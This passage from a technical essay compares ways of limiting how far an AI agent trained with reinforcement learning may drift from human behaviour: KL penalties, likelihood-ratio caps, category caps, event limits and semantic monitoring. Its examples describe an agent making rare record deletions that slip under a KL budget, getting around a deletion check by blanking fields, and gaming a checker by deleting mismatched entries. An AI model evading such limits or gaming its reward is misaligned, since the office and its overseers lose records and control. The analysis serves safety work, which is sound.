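| Chi-squared divergence per task | 100 | At least e¹⁰⁰ − 1 | 9 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 50.5% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
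| Largest likelihood ratio, exact text | 10,000 | At least e¹⁰⁰ | 10 |
| Largest likelihood ratio, "deleted records" or "did not" | 10,000 | 1 | At most 10 |

Policy A is the furthest from people only by the deletion count and the measure in the last row. It is the closest by KL divergence and the classifier. Chi-squared divergence and the exact-text ratio place Policy A further from people than Policy C, but they place Policy B, which is harmless, by far the furthest of the three.

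### KL divergence as a training control

KL divergence requires very little extra computation because training already computes the probability of every token. A program can therefore apply it as a penalty at each step while the developer monitors the total.

The penalty can also keep training stable. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a weight of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, using text from slightly outdated versions of the model. Their runs were unstable without a penalty and stable with a suitable one.

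*APO* (2025) reports that the penalty's benefit took longer to appear in a model that reasons about images. The model trained without the penalty scored higher on a visual math test for most of training, but its score eventually began to fall, while the score of the model trained with the penalty kept rising. The model trained with the penalty also did consistently better on general tests.

A KL penalty weight that stabilizes training may be far too small to limit rare acts. With a weight of 0.0001 and a reward of one point for a correct answer, the standard formula deducts only 0.0009 points from a response that has become 10,000 times as likely. A strict KL budget also permits Policy A while forbidding Policy B, and training can use the whole budget to make one harmful act more likely.

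Changes in style can hide such an act even from a developer who inspects the log-ratio of every transcript. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) points out that this log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so its variance grows with the length of the text. Policy B's log-ratio averages 100 per task and, if its tokens vary independently, typically varies by about 14 from task to task. If a policy with the same style also made deletions 10,000 times as likely, each deletion would add only 9.2 to the log-ratio, which is less than this typical variation.

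### Ratio caps for unknown harms

A ratio cap is the best choice when the developer can't list the possible harms, because it covers every event, whatever the proxy reward favors. Optimization can multiply the probability of a harmful act by at most the cap. Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling satisfy a cap by design, but verifying one for a trained policy is very hard.

The cap also limits improvement. If the scores of human trajectories follow a normal distribution, choosing from the top 10% raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations, the top 1% by 2.67, and the top 0.1% by 3.37. Each tenfold increase in the permitted harm therefore brings a smaller gain than the last.

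A cap on the likelihood ratio of exact text forbids Policy B because small differences in the probability of each wording multiply. Suppose people are evenly split between two wordings at every token, and Policy B chooses one of them 57% of the time. Each use of that wording multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.14. A text that always uses it exceeds a cap of 10 after 18 tokens, and a typical text by Policy B exceeds the cap after about 230 tokens, roughly the length of an email.

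Capping the probability of outcome categories avoids this. If the categories are "deleted records" and "did not", Policy B has a ratio of 1 in both and passes, while Policy A fails. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a KL penalty modified in a similar way, so that it compares only the total probabilities of good and bad answers. Because this penalty ignores the mix of answers within each group, it would not restrict how Policy B writes. But Policy A's divergence would still be only 0.082 nats, so coarse categories don't fix KL's weakness on rare events.

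The protection depends on the categories. Suppose a developer limits how many times as often as humans a policy can produce each of three outcomes, "deleted records", "paid the wrong person" and "everything else", and 99.9% of human tasks fall into the last category. No policy can make "everything else" more than about 1.001 times as likely, so a cap of 10 on it never has any effect. A policy could email the payroll to a customer in half of its tasks and still comply, because those tasks would count as "everything else".

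Finer categories would catch more of these acts, but each one needs its own estimate of the human rate, and for rare categories that estimate requires an enormous amount of human data. The finest categories are the exact texts, which bring back the problem with Policy B. A reasonable compromise is to compare the commands an agent sends to the records system and ignore the wording of its messages. This would cover unlisted commands as well as deletions, though not a mistaken "not" in an email. This comparison is also harder to compute, because the probability of a series of commands is a sum over all the texts that could accompany it.

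### Semantic distance and event limits

Semantic distance best matches the differences that readers of the agent's work notice, and it allows any improvement that preserves the chosen features. Because rare acts barely change it and it is easy to optimize against, it works better as an alarm than as a limit. The developer should keep it out of the training reward and read the most unusual transcripts closely.

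An event limit is the most direct protection against a known harm. A limit of five deletions per million tasks does not restrict greetings or faster filing. Checking that a policy meets the limit takes hundreds of thousands of tasks, but a developer can sometimes enforce the limit without measuring the rate. If the records system holds each deletion until a person approves it, Policy A produces 10,000 approval requests per million tasks instead of one, and the reviewers will soon notice.

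An event limit can fail because its definition misses other actions with the same effect. An agent that can't delete a record might overwrite every field with blanks, which destroys the same information without triggering the check. The agent will tend to learn a workaround like this if the proxy reward favors empty records and the agent tries it often enough during training.

### Combining the measures

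The measures fail in different ways, so a developer has good reason to use several. A KL penalty can stabilize training, event limits can cover known harms, and semantic distance can flag unexpected changes. A ratio cap is desirable for the remaining harms, but adding one at the end of training is less useful than it seems.

Best-of-n sampling can make an act at most n times as likely as it is under the model that produces the draws. If training has already made an act 100 times as likely as it is among people, best-of-4 sampling can raise that to as much as 400 times. The limit of n holds relative to people only if the draws come from the imitator itself and the imitator matches people on the acts in question.

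Selecting from an imitator gives a guarantee and modest gains, while training on the reward may bring larger gains but gives no guarantee about unlisted acts. An office could use the trained agent to draft letters and sort files that someone can restore, and an imitator with best-of-n sampling for tasks that need permission to delete records or send money.

### Working backward from tolerated harm

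Developers often adjust a penalty weight until the results look good. For a safety limit, it is better to start from the amount of harm the users can tolerate:

1. Find the human rate. Here people delete records in one task per million.
2. Count the tasks. If the agent does 2 million a year, people would cause about two deletions in the same work.
3. Decide how many events are acceptable. Suppose the office can restore ten lost records a year from paper files.
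4. Divide the acceptable number by the human number. The cap is 10/2 = 5.

A policy that picks at random from the best 20% of human trajectories meets this cap, as does best-of-5 sampling. Guaranteeing the same limit through KL divergence would require a budget of 0.000004 nats per task.

A cap of 5 allows ten deletions a year on average, which leaves a 42% chance of more than ten in any given year. To be 95% sure of having no more than ten, the office would need to lower the average to about 6.2 and the cap to 3.1.

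The human rate is uncertain too. If the estimate comes from one deletion in a million recorded tasks, the true rate could be as high as 4.7 per million at 95% confidence. Using that rate lowers the cap to 0.65, so even a perfect imitation of the clerks might exceed the limit. With ten deletions in 10 million recorded tasks, the upper estimate is 1.7 per million and the cap is 1.8. Better records of human mistakes can therefore raise the cap more than any change to the training method. If the imitator is more likely than people to make deletions, the developer must also divide the cap by the ratio of the imitator's rate to the human rate.

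Each kind of harm has its own cap. Suppose people pay the wrong person in one task in 10,000, or 200 times in 2 million tasks, and the office can tolerate 300 such payments. The cap for payments is then 300/200, or 1.5. A single cap on everything the agent does would have to be 1.5 as well, because that is lower than the deletion cap of 3.1, and the developer could then discard only the worst third of human trajectories. Separate caps on outcome categories would leave the deletion cap at 3.1.

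For some harms, the acceptable multiple of the human rate is always below 1. If people cause a certain disaster once in a billion tasks, and copies of the agent do 2 billion tasks a year, then exact imitation causes about two disasters a year. An office that can't accept this needs some other protection, such as removing the agent's ability to cause the disaster.

### Keeping the reference fixed

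Developers usually improve a model many times. Suppose they do so in ten rounds, and each round may at most double the probability of any act under the previous round's policy. After ten rounds, an act can be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as at the start, so deletions can rise from one task in a million to about one in 1,000. If nothing else changes, each round's policy diverges from the previous one by at most 0.0002 nats, so every round looks harmless on its own. If the cap were instead set relative to the original human reference, the deletion rate could never exceed two in a million.

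The clipping rule in common training methods is a limit of this kind. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that the usual setting lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears. The next round starts from the new value, so an action could go from a probability of one in a million to 1% in 51 rounds. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability to give unlikely tokens more room. With that limit, the same increase could take 38 rounds.

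Some developers also update the reference used in the KL penalty during training. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in a series of long runs. As training went on, the penalty tended to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. When progress stalled or test scores fell, the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and continued. One reset brought coding scores back up after a sharp drop. By the end, the model had gained 14.7% on math, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

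NVIDIA resets the reference because a fixed one penalizes useful changes along with harmful ones. That is a sound argument for building a better reasoner, and the results support it. But each reset returns the KL divergence to zero without moving the model any closer to people. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the policy as the reference, so a policy that drifts steadily in one direction stays about the same distance from its reference while its distance from the starting point keeps growing.

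A developer can still use a moving reference to stabilize training, as long as it measures the improvement budget from a separate, fixed reference. If people's behavior changes, for instance because the office adopts new rules, the developer should update the fixed reference from new human records, not from the agent's work.

### Move 37 and the cost of caution

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game surprised professional commentators, and some first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's model of human play gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals came to admire it.

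A ratio cap of 10 would have allowed AlphaGo to play the move at most once in 1,000 such positions. Playing it every time requires a ratio of 10,000, the same factor by which Policy A increases deletions. The ratio measures how unusual an act is, so it cannot distinguish a brilliant act from a disastrous one. KL divergence does worse here, because playing the move every time adds 9.2 nats at that single turn, more than 100 times Policy A's divergence over a whole task.

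AlphaGo estimated a similarly low probability for Lee's best-known move of the match, which he played in the only game he won. People sometimes make such moves, so a policy that samples from human behavior can find them, but a cap prevents it from relying on them.

How much improvement is lost by keeping a policy close to human behavior depends on the task. In Go, the worst result of a strange move is a lost game, and the program can test its ideas in millions of practice games, so there is little reason to limit its departure from human play. Office work offers fewer chances to do something both new and very good, and some unusual actions can't be undone. Caps on outcome categories can reduce the loss by restricting deletions and payments while leaving the agent free to find a better way of sorting the mail.

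A KL penalty can suppress rare successes as well as rare failures. *SAGE* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which the penalty stabilizes training but limits exploration. Suppose a strategy as rare as move 37 earns one point and everything else earns nothing. The best policy uses the strategy 69% of the time at a penalty weight of 0.1, but only 1.5% at 0.2.

Penalties can similarly reduce the performance of reasoning models. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.001 preserved the model's ability. A weight of 0.1 lowered its scores by more than five percentage points compared with no penalty, but made its text the most predictable to the original model. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy.

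*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that some of this loss is unavoidable with an ordinary penalty. KL divergence in either direction includes a term for how much the share of correct answers has changed. If the reference is sometimes wrong, the best penalized policy must also be wrong sometimes, because removing the last few errors would increase the penalty more than the reward.

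Tang and Munos found that models trained with a heavier KL penalty reached the same training reward at a lower divergence. A heavier penalty could therefore give a developer more training reward for a fixed KL budget, but the finding does not cover unmeasured harm.

### What developers do now

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the KL penalty. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) reviews the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. The developers of four models removed the penalty. Some of the other nine models may also have been trained without it, since some reports give few details of the training. TRL, a popular open-source training library, has lowered its default penalty weight from 0.04 to zero, according to *PrAg-PO*.

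*DAPO* gives the usual reason for dropping the restriction on how far a model moves from its starting point. Developers training from human feedback want to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far, but a model has to move far to learn to reason at length, so *DAPO* treats the restriction as unnecessary. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the final answer, which removes one of the main reasons for staying close to the starting point.

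DAPO brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 50% on a math competition, compared with 30% for the basic version of GRPO. Its breakdown of that gain covers changes to clipping, sampling, the loss and the treatment of overlong answers, but doesn't list the effect of dropping the KL penalty separately. The result therefore shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not how much keeping it would have lowered the score.

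The argument is convincing for math problems with a single correct answer but weaker for agents that act in the world. A program that checks whether accounts balance gives a full score to an agent that balances them by deleting the entries that don't match. Even simple automatic rewards can lead to similar behavior. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, a model rewarded for longer responses sometimes added extra formatting tags that contained no useful reasoning.

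Developers who keep the penalty mostly want stable training. NVIDIA used a weight of 0.0001 and argued that removing the penalty makes more sense for a base model than for one that can already reason. NVIDIA's starting model had learned from the written reasoning of a larger AI model, so even the original reference was not a model of human behavior.

Details of the penalty are also still changing. Pan reports that a developer of NeMo-RL, another training library, added Tang and Munos's corrected KL gradient in June 2025, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, the library adopted the correction for every run with a KL penalty. If one developer reported a penalty weight before that change and another reported the same weight after it, they could have been training with different gradients.

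### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that AI companies compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal left out where the first limit should be and who would enforce it.

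Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, and so leaves out everything the model learns in that stage. Kaplan's main example, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), is that three OpenAI models had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability. Kaplan would add a measure of ability after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

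Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies' figures are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and use different data.

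These proposals limit a model's capability, not its departure from human conduct. On human text, log perplexity equals the text's entropy, which is fixed, plus KL(people || model). A floor on perplexity therefore limits how closely a base model can match human writing, whereas an improvement budget limits how far an improved model may move away from human behavior. An office agent could stay within any perplexity limit and still delete records in every task, while a far more capable agent could treat the records exactly as the clerks do.
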